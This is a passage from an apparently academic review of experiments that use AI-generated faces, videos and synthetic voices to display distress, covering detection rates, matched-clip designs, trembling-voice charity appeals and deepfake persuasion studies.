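Lawrence's doctoral thesis, *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions* (2025), found mostly the opposite with a version of Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Participants generally saw the generated expressions as less intense than those in the photographs and recognized them less accurately. The exception was anger in Black women, which looked stronger and was easier to recognize in the generated images. Lawrence connects this to the stereotype of the "angry Black woman." A generator with that bias might add some anger to one messenger's distress and not to another's, so each messenger needs a separate pretest.

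The choice of generator or of photographs could explain the disagreement. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* argues that the standard collections of posed faces mostly contain exaggerated and uniform expressions. A generator that outperforms them may just be producing even clearer textbook expressions. The results for sadness in OwnYourAI's summary fit this explanation, since the generated faces showed the defining muscle movements more often than the photographs did.

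According to the summary, ChatGPT correctly labeled the emotion in all 98 generated images. This is weak validation because the generator and the labeler belong to the same system and may share errors about what grief looks like. An independent program would be a better check, and human raters would be better still.

### How often people spot a synthetic face

People are only slightly better than chance at spotting some current synthetic faces. In research described in Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 participants judged whether each of 96 faces was real or synthetic and were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

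The result also depended on the generator. Faces from a diffusion model looked less realistic than faces from a GAN, an older kind of generator. Yet when other participants rated trustworthiness from 1 to 7, the diffusion faces scored highest at 4.70, compared with 4.36 for the GAN faces and 4.03 for real ones. If a researcher made the neutral version with one generator and the weeping version with another, the choice of generators alone could therefore change trust by about a third of a point. Using a human actor for one version and a synthetic face for the other would be worse, because the faces could differ in how well people remember them as well as in how much people trust them. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) found that people remembered AI faces more accurately than real ones.

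Other studies report quite different results on detection. Lawrence's participants were good at spotting generated faces overall, especially those of men or people of color. They also tended to call faces AI-generated, whether or not they were, for every group except White men. In the 2023 research behind the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, people judged White AI faces to be human more often than they did real White faces. That didn't happen with faces of people of color, which the researchers attribute to training data consisting mostly of White faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, extend the problem to faces viewers already know.

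Hareli and David likewise conclude that participants couldn't reliably distinguish their images from photographs, but their studies can't establish this. Each participant saw only one image, which was always synthetic, although the instructions mentioned a mixture of real and synthetic faces. The average ratings were close to the "can't decide" point, but they would also be close to it if half the viewers were sure the face was real and half were sure it wasn't. The wide spread of the ratings suggests that opinions did vary a lot.

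All these rates come from people who were asked to judge still images, so none can replace a pretest of a weeping video. For measuring a display effect, the overall detection rate matters less than the difference between the versions. If 30 percent of viewers think the neutral woman is synthetic and 45 percent think the weeping one is, the two versions differ in how many viewers doubt she exists as well as in emotion. If both figures are 40 percent, the comparison is fairer, even though the clips fool fewer people on average.

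### Holding the face, voice and message fixed

Sui (2026), in *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, uses this kind of matching in video. Sui couldn't answer the title's question by observing real campaigns, because politicians known for an influencer style, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Zohran Mamdani, also differ from others in ideology, charisma and where they run. Sui therefore ran two preregistered experiments with AI-generated clips that kept a candidate's face, voice and message the same. The clips varied in visual style and in whether the script used the personal, relationship-building talk typical of influencers.

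Both changes made the candidate seem less competent without making them seem closer to viewers. Sui also analyzed 16,572 Instagram Reels from state legislative candidates and found that informal visuals predicted engagement. Without the controlled clips, a campaign could have mistaken that engagement for approval.

A study of emotion can borrow the design by keeping the style and script constant and varying the expression. With two factors, as in Sui's experiments, it could pair a neutral or distressed face with a neutral or distressed voice, giving four clips that separate the effect of the face from that of the voice. Matching the clips is harder here because weeping changes the face and voice that are supposed to stay the same, whereas the setting of a clip can be changed without altering the speaker's mouth. Clips in which the face and voice express different emotions may also seem implausible,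 like the clashing avatars in the Bamberg pilot.

### Altering a real speaker by a set amount

Another approach starts with one recording and changes only the expression. Arias, Soladié and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Transformation of Facial and Vocal Smiles in Real-Time Audiovisual Streams*, built software that does this for smiles. It finds the speaker's face in each frame, moves 12 points around the lips and lower eyelids, and stretches the image to fit. For the voice, it shifts the resonances that change when people stretch their lips. Separate numbers set the strength of the smile in the face and in the voice. The words, timing, identity and background stay the same because every version comes from the same recording.

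Ten participants rated how much the speakers were smiling. The face setting accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in ratings of silent video, and the voice setting accounted for 7 percent in ratings of sound alone. When 15 other people judged the speaker's emotional state from video with sound, the face setting accounted for 24 percent of the variation and the voice setting for almost none. A researcher who changes only the voice in a video may therefore find no effect because viewers are relying on the face. This may not apply to strong distress, since a sob is much easier to hear than a smile. Arias and colleagues didn't test whether the altered clips looked natural.

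*DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) is free software with exact settings for other vocal emotions. To make a voice sad, it lowers the pitch by 0.7 of a semitone and uses a filter to reduce the high frequencies. To make a voice afraid, it makes the pitch waver 8.5 times a second and adds a half-second swing in pitch at the start of each utterance. Listeners in France, Britain, Sweden and Japan recognized both emotions more often than chance, though only slightly in some countries. They identified the sad voice between 23 and 55 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

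The fearful voice, the closest to a trembling one, sounded artificial. French listeners gave it 22 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 52 for the sad voice and 65 for recordings of people expressing emotions themselves. Weaker settings sounded more natural. DAVID also can't change the speed of speech, which makes its sad voice less lifelike but keeps the two versions the same length.

Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, used the smile software during four-minute video dates between 31 single people, secretly strengthening or weakening the smiles each person saw. Nobody noticed the changes. Participants felt most attracted to each other when the software strengthened both smiles. Their ratings of how much their partner smiled didn't reliably change, although face-tracking software confirmed that the smiles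 had. This is a small study, but it suggests that a display can influence people without affecting their answers to a manipulation check, so researchers should also measure the display with software.

The main advantage of these tools over full generation is control. A researcher can produce five strengths of the same expression and see whether its effect keeps growing with strength or reverses when the expression becomes too strong. But their range is narrow. Arias and colleagues note that their method can't create textures missing from the original image, such as wrinkles, so it couldn't add tears either. The messenger is also a real person, and audiences may respond differently to an invented one.

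A researcher could combine the two approaches by generating one neutral clip of the flood victim and then altering only her expression and tone. *Shades of smiles* does something similar, editing neutral photographs of real people to show defined variants of a smile. The combined approach is probably the cleanest way to build a matched pair for mild sadness, but sobbing still requires full generation, with all the checks that involves.

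### What to publish about the clips

Hareli and David published their images, add-on models, workflows, analysis scripts and ratings of each image, which is a good standard to follow. Publishing a prompt isn't enough, since the tool that Compensis used never produced exactly the same image twice. A report on a study of synthetic distress should include:

- **The clips.** Every version that participants saw, at full quality, with the script and the exact duration.
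- **The tools.** The name and version of each image, video, voice and editing model, the dates of use, the settings, and the random seed if the tool provides one.
- **The prompts.** The complete text for both versions, any reference images or recordings, and every later edit.
- **Rejected outputs.** How many candidates the researchers generated for each version, how many they discarded and why, and whether the person choosing knew the hypothesis.
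- **Refusals.** Any prompts that the generator declined or softened, and how the researchers reworded them. If it refused "sobbing" but accepted "teary-eyed," the study tested mild distress, and its conclusions should say so.
- **The pretest.** The wording of each question, the number of raters, the results for every clip, and the differences that the researchers had decided to tolerate.
- **Physical measurements.** Pitch, pace, loudness, gaze direction and facial similarity for each pair.
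- **Permissions.** The consent of anyone whose face, voice or photographs went into the clips, including pictures used to train an add-on model.

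## What experiments with AI-generated faces and videos have found

Researchers have shown people AI-generated scientists, influencers, presidential candidates and a talking beluga whale, and measured what participants then believed, felt or chose. None of these experiments had the same synthetic messenger deliver the same words both calmly and in tears. Some changed the wording along with the face, some compared sadness with happiness, and others changed the medium but not the emotion. They still give a rough idea of what that comparison would show. Tears would probably have little effect on persuasion and a clearer effect, often negative, on what people think of the messenger.

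### Emotional delivery and sad faces

The best test of emotional delivery so far is *AI Can Correct but Not Convince*, a preregistered experiment with 996 participants. All of them watched a TikTok-style video containing health misinformation. A control group saw nothing more, and everyone else then saw one of sixteen videos correcting the misinformation. The speaker in the correction was either a scientist or an influencer, either human or AI-generated, and spoke either neutrally or emotionally.

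The corrections lowered belief in the misinformation by about 25 percent compared with no correction, and AI speakers were as effective as human ones. The emotional style had no effect on belief, trust in the speaker, the credibility of the correction or willingness to share it.

That result rules out a large effect but not a small one. Even with no control group, at most 498 people could have seen each style, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. For AI speakers alone, the detectable difference is about 0.25 standard deviations. An effect as small as the advantage of video over text that Wittenberg and colleagues found would probably have gone undetected. An emotional style can also include the wording, and it can convey emotions other than sadness, such as alarm, which is more fitting when correcting a health myth.

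Averaging results for human and AI speakers is also risky, because emotion might help one and hurt the other. Something like this happened in an experiment on virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. 400 US adults aged 18 to 34 saw a mock Instagram post for a children's charity. The post came from either a human influencer or a virtual one of the same gender, age and general appearance, and participants knew which. The influencer either smiled or hung her head with her mouth turned down, and wrote either formally or casually. Every post had the same picture of the children and the same description of their needs.

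The researchers measured perceived authenticity on a scale from 1 to 7. These averages, which combine the formal and casual posts, are worked out from the reported results:

| | Happy post | Sad post |
|---|---|---|
| Human influencer | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Virtual influencer | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The virtual influencer scored about a point lower, or 0.6 standard deviations, when she looked sad than when she looked happy. The human influencer's score changed little. The virtual influencer did best with a happy face and casual language, and in that combination she seemed more authentic than the human one.

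The study had no neutral version, so the happy face may have raised the ratings, and the result doesn't show that audiences reject sadness from an artificial messenger. The words also changed with the face, from terms like "cheer" to terms like "heartbreak", and may have affected the ratings too. The authenticity scale combined "genuine" with "seems real to me", and people who know that a character is computer-generated may give her a low rating on the second item whatever they think of her sadness. Viewers can judge whether a person is sincere separately from whether the footage is real. When 601 people explained their reactions to political deepfakes, those who distrusted a plausible one mostly cited the politician's insincerity, while implausible ones also made people doubt the footage.

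Intention to donate didn't differ reliably by influencer, emotion or language. The researchers nevertheless reported an indirect effect through authenticity, because participants who found the influencer more authentic were also more willing to donate. But the researchers didn't randomly assign perceived authenticity, so this link may not be causal. Only 100 people saw the virtual influencer express each emotion, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between emotions in willingness to donate only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

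### Distress in the picture or the words

A campaign can also show suffering in a picture rather than in the messenger. Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, had 344 people chat for three minutes with an optimistic or pessimistic text chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Before the chat, some participants saw an AI-generated picture of a polar bear and her two cubs in either serene or alarming conditions, and the rest saw no picture. Afterwards, everyone decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

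The pictures conveyed the intended emotion. In a pretest with 50 people, the alarming picture scored 1.65 for pleasantness on a nine-point scale and the serene one scored 8.79. But donations were highest among people who saw no picture and lowest among those who saw the alarming one. Donations after the serene picture fell in between and didn't differ reliably from either. When Genç and colleagues combined the two picture groups, seeing any picture lowered the average donation by about €0.97. People who saw no picture also reported the most empathy for the cause.

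The loss may therefore come from showing any picture, which would make it closer to an effect of the medium than an effect of distress. People might see a polar bear pop-up just before a request for money as a tactic, although the experiment didn't test that. The result is a reason not to assume that pictures of suffering will always raise money. It is less relevant to a weeping flood victim, because the polar bear was the one in need and the chatbot asking for money had no face.

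The pessimistic chatbot seemed less trustworthy, benevolent and competent than the optimistic one, and people felt less close to it. It also collected slightly less, €4.82 against €5.42, though that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In a text-only follow-up with 360 people, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, again found that pessimism lowered trust and left people in a worse mood, but people tended to give more to the pessimistic chatbots. A pessimistic tone therefore probably damages the chatbot's image, but its effect on donations is unclear.

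In *Unmasking political deception*, Solomon, Madsen and Zulato had ChatGPT write speeches designed to evoke trust, empathy and inspiration, and made deepfakes of Joe Biden and Donald Trump delivering them. Other deepfakes had Biden give Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speech and Trump give Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. The 261 participants watched both politicians in one of these versions or in real campaign speeches, then rated them on five-point scales.

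Trust, empathy and inspiration didn't differ reliably between the versions for either politician. Solomon and colleagues had predicted similar ratings, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, finding no reliable difference is weak support for that prediction. The study could easily have missed a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. Each version also had its own script, so an inspiring speech could have made up for an unconvincing face, or vice versa.

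The empathy question shows how feeling and judgment get mixed up. It asked whether the speaker "understands the concerns of ordinary people", and a viewer could hold that opinion of a politician without feeling anything. Political affiliation also accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in how authentic Trump seemed and 25 percent for Biden, which left little room for the videos to affect the ratings. Viewers have no prior opinion of an unknown flood victim, so her face and voice could influence them more.

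### From text to a generated face

Other researchers have varied the medium but not the emotion displayed. *Let’s Get Reel* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on foreign policy that compared scenarios presented as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text without images, and a short text. The researchers expected the video to arouse the strongest feelings and shift policy preferences the most.

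The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness. If the researchers had compared the video only with the short text, they could have credited the moving pictures with an advantage that the plain long text also had.

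Avatars did better in *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The researchers assigned 576 US adults to talk for at least five minutes with one of four avatars, to type to a chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Each had a synthetic voice and a still, slightly cartoonish image. The chatbot and all four avatars could draw on the same facts about packaging.

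Before and after the conversation, participants chose between four pairs of everyday products, where one product in each pair had less packaging. They also answered questions about their environmental attitudes. The table shows how far each avatar was ahead of the text chatbot afterwards, adjusted for earlier answers:

| Avatar | Low-packaging choices (0 to 4) | Environmental attitudes (1 to 7) |
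|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.51 | +0.41 |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.60 | +0.27 |
| Emma Watson | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 | +0.11 (not reliable) |

The last row is the fairest measure of the medium effect, since the unnamed woman and the chatbot had similar instructions and neither had a famous persona. An advantage of 0.40 means about two extra low-packaging choices for every five people. The text chatbot did no better than having no conversation. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn can't tell whether the face, the voice or speaking aloud made the difference, but the spoken conversation seems a more likely cause because the face never moved.

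The choices also had no consequences, because nobody bought anything. People who had no conversation improved by 0.57 choices just from doing the task twice, which suggests that many had guessed its purpose. A spoken conversation about packaging may have made that purpose even more obvious.

This study conveyed distress only through the whale's words. The whale spoke as an animal whose home was changing, and 22 of the 97 people who talked to it wrote afterward about affected animals or ecosystems. One said the conversation had made them "more empathetic to Beluga whales". About two months later, among the 287 people who returned, only the whale group still made reliably more low-packaging choices than the group without a conversation. But the whale group didn't make reliably more of these choices than the other avatar groups, and some participants had talked to their avatar again in the meantime.

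Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, kept the medium and script the same and changed only whether the speaker was recorded or synthetic. In their third experiment, 365 people watched a lesson on viruses, about seven minutes long, in which AI generated the presenter's face, his voice, both or neither. Flaws in the synthetic versions made the message less credible and the speaker less vivid, but people learned about as much from them as from the recorded one.

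Wegmann and colleagues made these clips in 2023 by animating a small, 256-by-256-pixel portrait, so a current generator would probably put the speaker at less of a disadvantage. The result is still a good reason to match weeping and calm clips on quality.

### Feeling, belief and choice

The effects found in these experiments vary by the outcome measured, and feelings seem the easiest to change. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants in 10 countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. According to UT San Antonio, where Kang teaches, deepfakes don't always deceive people but do provoke strong feelings.

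A deepfake that puts shocking words in a politician's mouth can anger people because of the words, so their anger doesn't show that a generated face is especially moving. *Let's Get Reel* controlled the content more closely and found that video produced no more feeling than a long text.

Opinions of the messenger also change fairly easily, and in these studies they tend to be less favorable when the messenger is artificial. In the experiment on health misinformation, people rated AI speakers as less trustworthy and less credible than human speakers on every dimension, and were less willing to share their videos. Participants who tended to defer to AI showed no extra preference for humans. Yet the AI speakers corrected false beliefs just as well. A campaign that relies on people sharing a correction would have reason to prefer a human speaker, while one that can pay to show people the video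 might not.

Of the outcomes measured, choices are the hardest to predict from the others. The avatars changed what people did in the shopping task but not the share of a bonus they pledged to a climate cause, which was between 2.3 percentage points lower and 1.4 points higher than in the group that had no conversation. Willingness to share climate information and support for climate policies didn't change reliably either. The virtual influencer seemed less authentic when sad, but donation intentions didn't reliably fall. None of the experiments recorded people actually donating or sharing anything, so even the results on "choice" reflect what people said or did on a screen without giving up any money.

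For the weeping flood victim, this suggests that a fall in trust would be poor evidence that she had failed to persuade people.

### Are synthetic faces too flat?

One explanation for the weak effects is that generated faces don't show enough emotion. If a researcher asks for grief and gets something closer to mild concern, the experiment hasn't tested grief.

Face-swapped videos offer some support for this. In a face swap, software replaces an actor's face with somebody else's, and the new face should in theory keep the actor's expressions. Researchers used expression-reading software to compare face swaps with authentic videos and found less emotion in the face swaps, especially less negative emotion. Audiences also reacted less emotionally to the face swaps. These weaker reactions were associated with higher credibility, so a less expressive face may even help a fake pass unnoticed, although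 this is only a correlation.

Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026), in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, trained a program on authentic videos to tell positive, neutral and negative expressions apart by the rhythm and smoothness of facial movements. The program recognized 50 percent of the negative expressions in new authentic videos but only 25 percent in face swaps. For positive expressions the rate fell from 81 to 63 percent, while for neutral ones it rose from 47 to 58 percent.

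One would expect this if face-swapping flattened emotion, especially negative emotion. But the percentages imply that there were only 12 negative clips of each kind, so the drop from 50 to 25 percent means the program recognized three clips instead of six. It was also not very good at recognizing negative expressions to begin with.

Murphy and colleagues also found that a similar program could tell fake from real in 72 percent of emotional videos and 56 percent of unemotional ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, a weeping face may be easier to identify as synthetic than a calm one, and a weak display effect could then mean that disbelief offset some of the sympathy.

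Other evidence counts against the idea that AI-generated faces are emotionally flat. In *Facial expressions analysis for deep fake and genuine video recognition* (2024), participants reported neutrality more often for real videos (70 percent) than for deepfakes (62.5 percent). If the deepfakes were flat, the result should have been the reverse. Hareli and David's still images conveyed sadness clearly, even though viewers found the sad ones less natural than the neutral ones.

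Flatness also doesn't explain the most relevant null result, which comes from the virtual influencer experiment. People rated the sad posts 5.71 out of 7 for sadness and the happy ones 1.86. Some of that gap must come from the captions, but participants clearly understood that the influencer was sad, and they were no more willing to donate. The polar bear picture scored near the top of the distress scale, and donations fell.

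Flatness may well weaken emotional displays in older face swaps, but it's a poor general explanation. It is also little help in understanding current video generators, which create the performance themselves and could just as easily exaggerate the emotion.

### Do faces add little to a message people already understand?

The other explanation is that people learn most of what they need from the words. Once they know that a flood destroyed the woman's house and that the town has no flood wall, they learn little from her tears that they hadn't already guessed.

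The results of *Let's Get Reel* fit this well, since adding detail made a difference but converting it into video didn't. So do the results of the lessons on viruses, where people learned about as much from a less credible presenter. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), a review of AI-generated teaching, describes another experiment in which 447 people learned equally well from human and AI-generated videos, although they enjoyed the human ones slightly more. Learning is different from being persuaded, but research on persuasion has found similar results. Video is only slightly more persuasive than text, and according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. In the charity study by Small and Verrochi, a sad child's face no longer raised sympathy when people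 had read about the child's cancer and weren't distracted.

The avatar study is the main evidence against the view that faces add little. The text chatbot had the same facts as the unnamed woman but did not change people's choices, while a spoken conversation with her did. Perhaps people paid more attention when they had to talk. If so, the medium matters most when it gets people to take in a message they would otherwise skim, and faces may still add little once they have taken it in. This would also explain why the avatars changed choices about packaging, the subject of the conversation, but not donations or support for climate policy.

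Some of these effects were negative, however. The polar bear pictures reduced donations, and the sad virtual influencer seemed less authentic than the happy one. A face may have no effect because people already understand the message, but that wouldn't explain a negative effect. Suspicion might explain it, as it did for the sad faces in charity advertisements.

On balance, the idea that faces add little to persuasion explains more of the results than the flat expressions of AI-generated faces do, at least for beliefs and attitudes. But small samples are a serious alternative explanation, because most of these experiments would have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, about what an emotional display might be expected to add.

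The explanations make different predictions. If the displays are too flat, sobbing should persuade more than a downcast look, however much viewers already know about the flood. If the words have already moved viewers, sobbing should add little to a detailed account but might help a single sentence. A researcher could test both predictions by pairing calm, sad and sobbing versions of the same woman with both a short and a long account of the flood.

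### What each study can show about distress

| Study | What changed | What it can show about distress | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* | Emotional style; human or AI speaker | Emotional delivery has no large average effect on belief or sharing | The effect of sadness or tears in particular, or any small effect |
| Virtual influencer experiment | Emotion in face and words; human or virtual influencer | A character known to be virtual can seem less authentic when sad than when happy | Sad against neutral, the face apart from the words, or real gifts |
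| Genç and colleagues, polar bear pictures | Emotion in a picture and in the words; picture or none | A distressing picture of the victim can go with lower gifts than no picture | The effect of distress in the messenger's own face |
| Genç and colleagues, text only | Emotional tone of the words | Gloomy words can lower trust without lowering gifts | Anything about faces or voices |
| Solomon and colleagues | Script; real or deepfake politician | Very little, since no version displayed distress by design | The effect of a display when the words stay the same |
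| *Let’s Get Reel* | Medium | A generated video may add little to a detailed account | Whether a weeping speaker would have changed that |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Medium and persona | A spoken account of harm can move people without a moving face | Which part of the avatar mattered, or what visible distress would add |
| Wegmann and colleagues | Recorded or synthetic face and voice | Flaws in a synthetic speaker can lower credibility, so weeping and calm clips need equal quality | The effect of any emotion |
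| Face-swap deepfakes compared with authentic videos | Authentic or face-swapped footage | Face-swapping can weaken negative expressions and the audience's reactions | Whether stronger distress would persuade more |
| Murphy and colleagues | Authentic or face-swapped footage | Movements that convey negative emotion may not survive a face swap | How people respond to the message, or how newer generators perform |

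## What experiments with synthetic voices have found

Researchers have compared one synthetic voice reading the same words with and without a tremble that signaled distress, a comparison missing from the experiments with synthetic faces. The tremble made people more willing to donate to charity. Other voice experiments give reasons for caution, because although listeners usually recognize emotion in a synthetic voice, their beliefs about the speaker often seem to matter more.

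### How a voice carries distress

The rate at which a speaker's vocal folds open and close, measured in hertz (cycles per second), determines the pitch of the voice. Distress changes pitch and several other vocal features, and the changes depend on the kind of distress.

| Feature | What it is | Typical change in distress | How a researcher can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How high the voice sounds | Lower and flatter in quiet sadness, higher in fear or crying | A numeric setting, or editing afterwards |
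| Rate | Syllables per second | Slower in sadness, often faster in fear | A numeric setting |
| Pauses | Silences within and between sentences | Longer, and in unexpected places | Marks in the script |
| Loudness | The strength of the sound | Softer in sadness | A numeric setting |
| Jitter | Tiny irregularities in the timing of the vibrations | Often greater when emotion is strong | Mostly editing afterwards |
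| Shimmer | Tiny irregularities in the strength of the vibrations | Often greater when emotion is strong | Mostly editing afterwards |
| Tremor | A regular waver, several times a second | Common in fear and close to tears | Editing afterwards, or a written instruction |

Jitter and tremor both make a voice unsteady, but on different time scales. The usual measure of jitter is:

Jitter = average difference in length between neighboring vibrations ÷ average length of a vibration

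In a voice pitched at 200 hertz, each vibration lasts 5 milliseconds. If neighboring vibrations differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds on average, jitter is 1 percent, and a listener may hear a slight roughness. In a tremor that wavers eight times a second, the pitch rises and falls smoothly once every 25 vibrations, and the voice seems to shake.

The features with numeric settings are the easiest to study. For example, *What makes a conversational agent sound trustworthy?* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the pitch, loudness and speaking rate of synthesized speech. Newer generators take instructions in words. These instructions may produce more lifelike distress, but they can change every feature in the table at once.

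Software can measure all seven features, but researchers still need people to judge whether the result sounds like grief. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, which presents a benchmark for voice AI, reports that AI models used as judges sometimes seemed to infer emotion from the text instead of the sound. Such a model might label a flat reading of "The river took our house" as sorrowful.

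### The trembling voice

For *Morphing Vulnerable Machines*, Efthymiou (2020) started with an ordinary synthetic voice from Amazon Polly, a commercial speech service. He used the Praat Vocal Toolkit, a set of sound-editing tools, to make its pitch waver while keeping the words and other vocal features the same. He set the size of the waver in semitones, which are steps of about 6 percent in pitch. A rise of two semitones takes a voice from 200 hertz to about 224, and a rise of four takes it to about 252.

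The 379 participants in his first study heard seven short sentences in the original voice or with the waver set to two, three or four semitones. The wavering voices seemed more vulnerable, powerless, submissive and neurotic. Judging by the reported test results, the version accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in how powerless the voice seemed, conventionally a medium effect, and 13 percent of the variation in how submissive it seemed, a nearly large one.

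In the second study, 466 people each listened to one of six versions of an advertisement, in which the waver in the speaker's voice increased in half-semitone steps. Trust fell when the waver was strongest. Efthymiou also reports that more waver made the speaker seem older and physically smaller. The evidence on size is weaker than he suggests, because the test statistic he gives corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, not below 0.05.

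*Designing Vulnerable Conversational AI* (Efthymiou and Hildebrand, 2022) tested the trembling voice in charity appeals. Its three studies found evidence that the tremble made the AI agent seem more psychologically vulnerable, that listeners then felt more empathic concern, and that those who felt more concern were more willing to donate. Empathic concern means feeling *for* someone, so this is a complementary reaction rather than contagion.

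A large field experiment with online charity advertisements gave a similar result. The trembling voice raised the click-through rate (the share of displays that lead to a click) and lowered the cost per impression (what the charity pays each time the advertisement appears). The higher click-through rate may have contributed to the lower cost, since advertising platforms often charge less for advertisements that attract more clicks.

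This is the most direct test of synthetic distress so far. The tremble is a display effect in the strict sense, the outcome is relevant to a real campaign, and the people in the field experiment were not answering a questionnaire. Because the laboratory and field results agree, it is fairly believable that a trembling synthetic voice can help a charity appeal.

The effect on the amount donated is less certain. A click shows interest, and people can say they are willing to donate without giving any money. A large percentage increase in clicks can also be a small absolute one. If 1 percent of displays normally led to a click, an increase of a fifth would mean two more clicks per thousand displays, and a researcher would need about 43,000 displays of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Platforms may also show each version to the users they expect to click on it, so the audiences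 would differ as well as the voices.

As in the charity experiments with sad faces, the researchers randomized the emotional display but not people's reactions to it, so how the display raised donations is less certain than that it did. Age could also explain the result. If a wavering voice sounds older, listeners may have given because they pictured a frail old person rather than a distressed one. A study of the flood victim could check this by adding an older but steady voice. If that voice raised donations as much as the trembling one, distress would be the wrong explanation.

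A tremble is also only one sign of distress, and it is milder than sobbing. Trust fell at the strongest setting, so stronger signs of distress would not necessarily work better.

Expressing concern about somebody else may not work the same way. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), 60 people talked with a robot or a voice chatbot about Katie Banks, a fictional woman in need of help. An empathetic tone did not significantly change how many hours they were willing to volunteer for her. With about 30 people per tone, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it is only weak evidence against the trembling-voice result. The two results are also hard to compare because the trembling agent itself seemed vulnerable, while the empathetic one was speaking about a third person.

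### Recognizing synthetic sadness

Sadness in a synthetic voice can't add much if listeners don't hear it. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu compared Mandarin sentences recorded by two trained speakers with the same sentences generated by Seed-TTS, a speech generator. The wording was neutral, as in an announcement that a package would arrive that day. The 38 listeners chose among five labels, so guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time.

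| Intended emotion | Human voice recognized | Synthetic voice recognized |
|---|---|---|
| All five emotions | 79.82% | 72.65% |
| Sadness | 81.87% | 69.85% |
| Fear | 69.47% | 61.08% |

Listeners recognized synthetic sadness far more often than chance, but the gap in recognition between human and synthetic voices was larger for sadness than for the five emotions together. Listeners rated the emotions about equally intense in both kinds of voice, but they rated the synthetic voices much less natural, at about 4.0 out of 7 compared with 5.5 for the human voices.

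Fan and Liu attribute part of that difference to jitter and shimmer, which correlated with naturalness at 0.73 and 0.76. They think synthetic speech is too smooth. This is reasonable, but human recordings could have more jitter and also sound more natural for some other reason, and pooling them with synthetic clips would then produce the same correlation. Adding jitter to half of the synthetic clips would be a better test.

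According to the description of the method, each listener heard 20 clips, which would make 760 judgments, but the reported test implies 1,900. The test also treats every judgment as independent, although each listener made many, so the difference of seven percentage points is less precise than it looks.

Generators have improved since then. Askable Labs (2026), a research company, runs VOICE-H, a benchmark in which people compare synthetic speech with the original interview recordings. By October 2026 it covered 17 generators and 15,217 comparisons. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* that AI voices beat the human recordings on emotion in the first round, which had nine generators and 300 participants. Participants preferred a voice whose emotion fitted the words over one that only sounded human.

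That doesn't prove that current generators express grief better than people. According to MediaPost, the question was how well the emotion and tone matched the text, and the selected clips included stories of frustration or excitement. A person talking unguardedly in an interview may also sound less expressive than a generated performance of the transcript. Still, researchers starting a study today should not assume that the gap Fan and Liu found still exists. MediaPost also reports that overly theatrical delivery counted against a voice, as robotic delivery did.

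### When the neutral voice sounds fake

Many people expect synthetic voices to sound flat, which affects how they hear the neutral version. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a listening study of phone scams, found that participants often mistook expressive AI clips for human speech and restrained human recordings for AI. Emotion may therefore make a voice seem more real, though there are some signs that it makes a synthetic face easier to spot.

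A flat voice can also make listeners doubt the story. *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024) describes personal stories told in synthetic voices to protect the speakers. Listeners who didn't know about the anonymization sometimes took the lack of emotion as a sign of insincerity, and one wrote, "I believe it was a mostly made up story." Some listeners who knew about it praised the emotion in the voice as genuine, which uninformed listeners rarely did. Knowing about the anonymization may have changed how expressive listeners expected the voices to be.

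Suppose a flat voice telling the flood victim's story raises $3.50 per listener, a composed but natural one raises $4.00, and a trembling one raises $4.20. A researcher who used the flat voice as the neutral version would report a display effect of $0.70, but $0.50 of that would come from replacing a voice that sounded fake. The neutral version should therefore sound like a calm person.

Even a good synthetic voice may work less well than text. *The empathic voice penalty* reports studies with 799 people in which spoken messages of empathy seemed lower in quality than written ones and made recipients feel less heard. The penalty also occurred with human speakers but was especially large for AI, and the researchers point to a sense of uncanniness. If this negative medium effect extends to requests for help, a distressed voice could be more persuasive than a neutral voice but still less persuasive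 than text.

### The same clip with a different label

Fan and Liu's second study tested how much the listener's belief about the speaker matters. They told 26 people that every clip was human and 27 that every clip was AI-generated, but both groups heard a mixture of the two, drawn from the same eight recordings. Each participant listened to an angry, a happy, a neutral and a sad clip, each set in a short scenario.

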